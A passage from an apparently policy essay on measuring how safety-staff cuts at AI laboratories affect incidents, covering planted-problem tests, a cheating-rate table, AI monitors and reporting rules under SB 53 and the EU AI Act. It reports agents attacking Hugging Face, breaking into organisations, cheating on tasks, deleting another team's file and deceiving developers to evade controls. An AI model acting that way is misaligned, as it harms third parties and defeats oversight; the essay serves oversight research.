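The number of incidents needed is higher in practice, because a staff cut is likely to reduce detection too. In the earlier invented example, the share of incidents recorded fell from 72 to 40 percent. With the same fall, a doubling of true incidents would appear as an 11 percent rise in recorded incidents, and the laboratory would need about 1,340 recorded incidents before the cut to detect it. Incidents also come in clusters. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one incident or 700. If clustering makes the variance of the incident count twice its average, the comparison needs twice as many incidents.

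A laboratory that had five serious incidents a year and logged 50 near misses for each would record 250 near misses a year. That is enough to detect a rise of about 27 percent from one year to the next, provided that staff kept reporting near misses after the cut.

A better method is to plant problems, such as a practice task with a known loophole or a simulated break-in by an agent, and count how many the staff catch. If they caught 80 percent before a cut and 60 percent after it, about 80 planted problems in each period would give the same statistical power. The laboratory could finish the test in weeks. It would measure detection rather than harm, and staff might learn to recognise the fakes.

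A laboratory that already planned to reorganise could also do so in stages and choose at random which product teams go first. The random order would make the reorganisation an experiment and remove the usual doubt about whether the teams that changed were already having problems.

### Measures that don't depend on the firm

People outside a laboratory sometimes notice an incident first. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the July 2026 attack and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Victims would therefore keep reporting incidents even if a laboratory dismissed everyone who looks for them. Their reports are far from complete, though, because not all of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed.

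Outsiders also compile lists of misbehaviour by AI agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, too few to divide among several companies and compare over time. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports collected from users' public posts. Nobody has verified them, and the AI model that categorised them rated only 121 as severe, spread across many products. The total will also rise as more people use agents and complain about them, whether or not companies cut safety staff.

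Standardised tests avoid that problem, because every model faces the same situations. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such tests in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These are some of the results from the two sources:

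| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Grok's score is weak evidence about the effect of safety staff leaving xAI, because scores vary widely even within one company. Google's models range from 8 to 63 percent, and Gray Swan's reports on Neon and Hydrogen are dated six days apart. Google's safety staff can't have changed much in six days, so something else about the models, possibly their size, cost or training, must explain most of that difference. OpenAI has the lowest scores despite having broken up more safety teams than any other laboratory in the record. That doesn't show that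 breaking up teams is harmless, because the companies don't publish comparable staffing figures and the tracker started too late to have scores from before the cuts.

The tracker could be more useful for studying future cuts. If a laboratory dismissed its testers in 2027, researchers could compare the change in its scores with the change in other laboratories' scores. They would need many releases, because the scores are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so if its successor scored 7 percent, the increase could be due to chance.

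Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it isn't entirely disinterested. Its reports cover released models, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing. A laboratory could therefore become much worse at controlling its internal models while its public scores stayed excellent.

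The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also measures cheating independently. It uses an AI monitor to read the full record of a model's reasoning and actions, and warns that its figures are lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. A comparison over time would have to use the same monitor on old and new records.

### What laboratories have to report

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include death or injury resulting from model tampering, model theft or loss of control, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The National Law Review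 also lists cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because the deadline starts at discovery, a laboratory that stops looking for incidents will have fewer to report.

A state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. If the official count leaves out an attack on another company by hundreds of agents, it will probably be close to zero in most years, and a change from zero to one would mean very little.

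From 2027, the emergency office will publish yearly totals of incident reports, without naming the companies, according to McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm. The California Legislature also exempted the reports from public records requests. Researchers will therefore be unable to match incidents to a laboratory that cut its safety staff unless the company discloses them.

The rules may become broader. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web) reports that OpenAI asked in August for the law to cover models still in training or testing, and wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November for wider incident reporting and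 compulsory outside oversight, but these are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents and what they are doing about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the reporting form that the Commission issued in November 2025. Developers can also choose to sign a code of practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories must set up and resource a process for tracking incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. Cutting the staff who do this tracking could therefore create a compliance problem, although the code sets no minimum number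 of staff.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions. It is doubtful that the office has enough people to do more than that. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

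### Disclosing headcounts and assessing changes in advance

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to require a laboratory to disclose how many safety staff it has. The closest existing duty requires large platforms in the EU to report their moderators by language, but it covers content moderation, not model testing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. A laboratory that had named a team in its framework might have to publish a revision after closing that team. But the law leaves developers to describe their own practices, so they can avoid this by not naming teams. None of the headline recommendations that California announced in November concerns staffing.

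Companies could easily publish a yearly count of their safety staff, which would at least let researchers date large cuts. By itself, the count would not show most of the changes at AI laboratories so far, shorter testing times, or cuts in computing power. Companies could also inflate it by adding "safety" to more job titles. To be useful, the disclosure would have to list the main safety tasks, the staff time and computing power for each, and who can delay a release.

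An assessment before each major change would state in writing who will take over the work, which a headcount can't show. Before the reported change to its Preparedness team in July 2026, for example, OpenAI would have had to name who would decide which catastrophic risks to test for, who would check that the tests covered new abilities, and who could stop a test that went wrong. It would also have had to give a date for the change, which would have reduced argument about whether and when the team had closed.

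Such an assessment could also include a prediction. If a laboratory thinks that moving safety researchers into product teams will make its models safer, it could say beforehand which measures should improve and by when, then run the planted-problem tests before and after the move. A regulator that received these forecasts from several laboratories could learn more in two years than from decades of serious-incident reports.

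The assessment takes up safety staff's time, and a laboratory that reorganises every few months might spend a lot of it on paperwork. Companies might also put off sensible changes, or avoid creating a team that would be awkward to close later. Limiting the rule to changes that affect catastrophic risks or the power to stop a release would avoid some of these problems.

The assessment would also need a regulator with the power to act on it, as Britain's nuclear sites have and Texas City did not. An AI regulator that could halt a reorganisation would have to use that power cautiously, because it would often have no more evidence of a team's value than the laboratory has.
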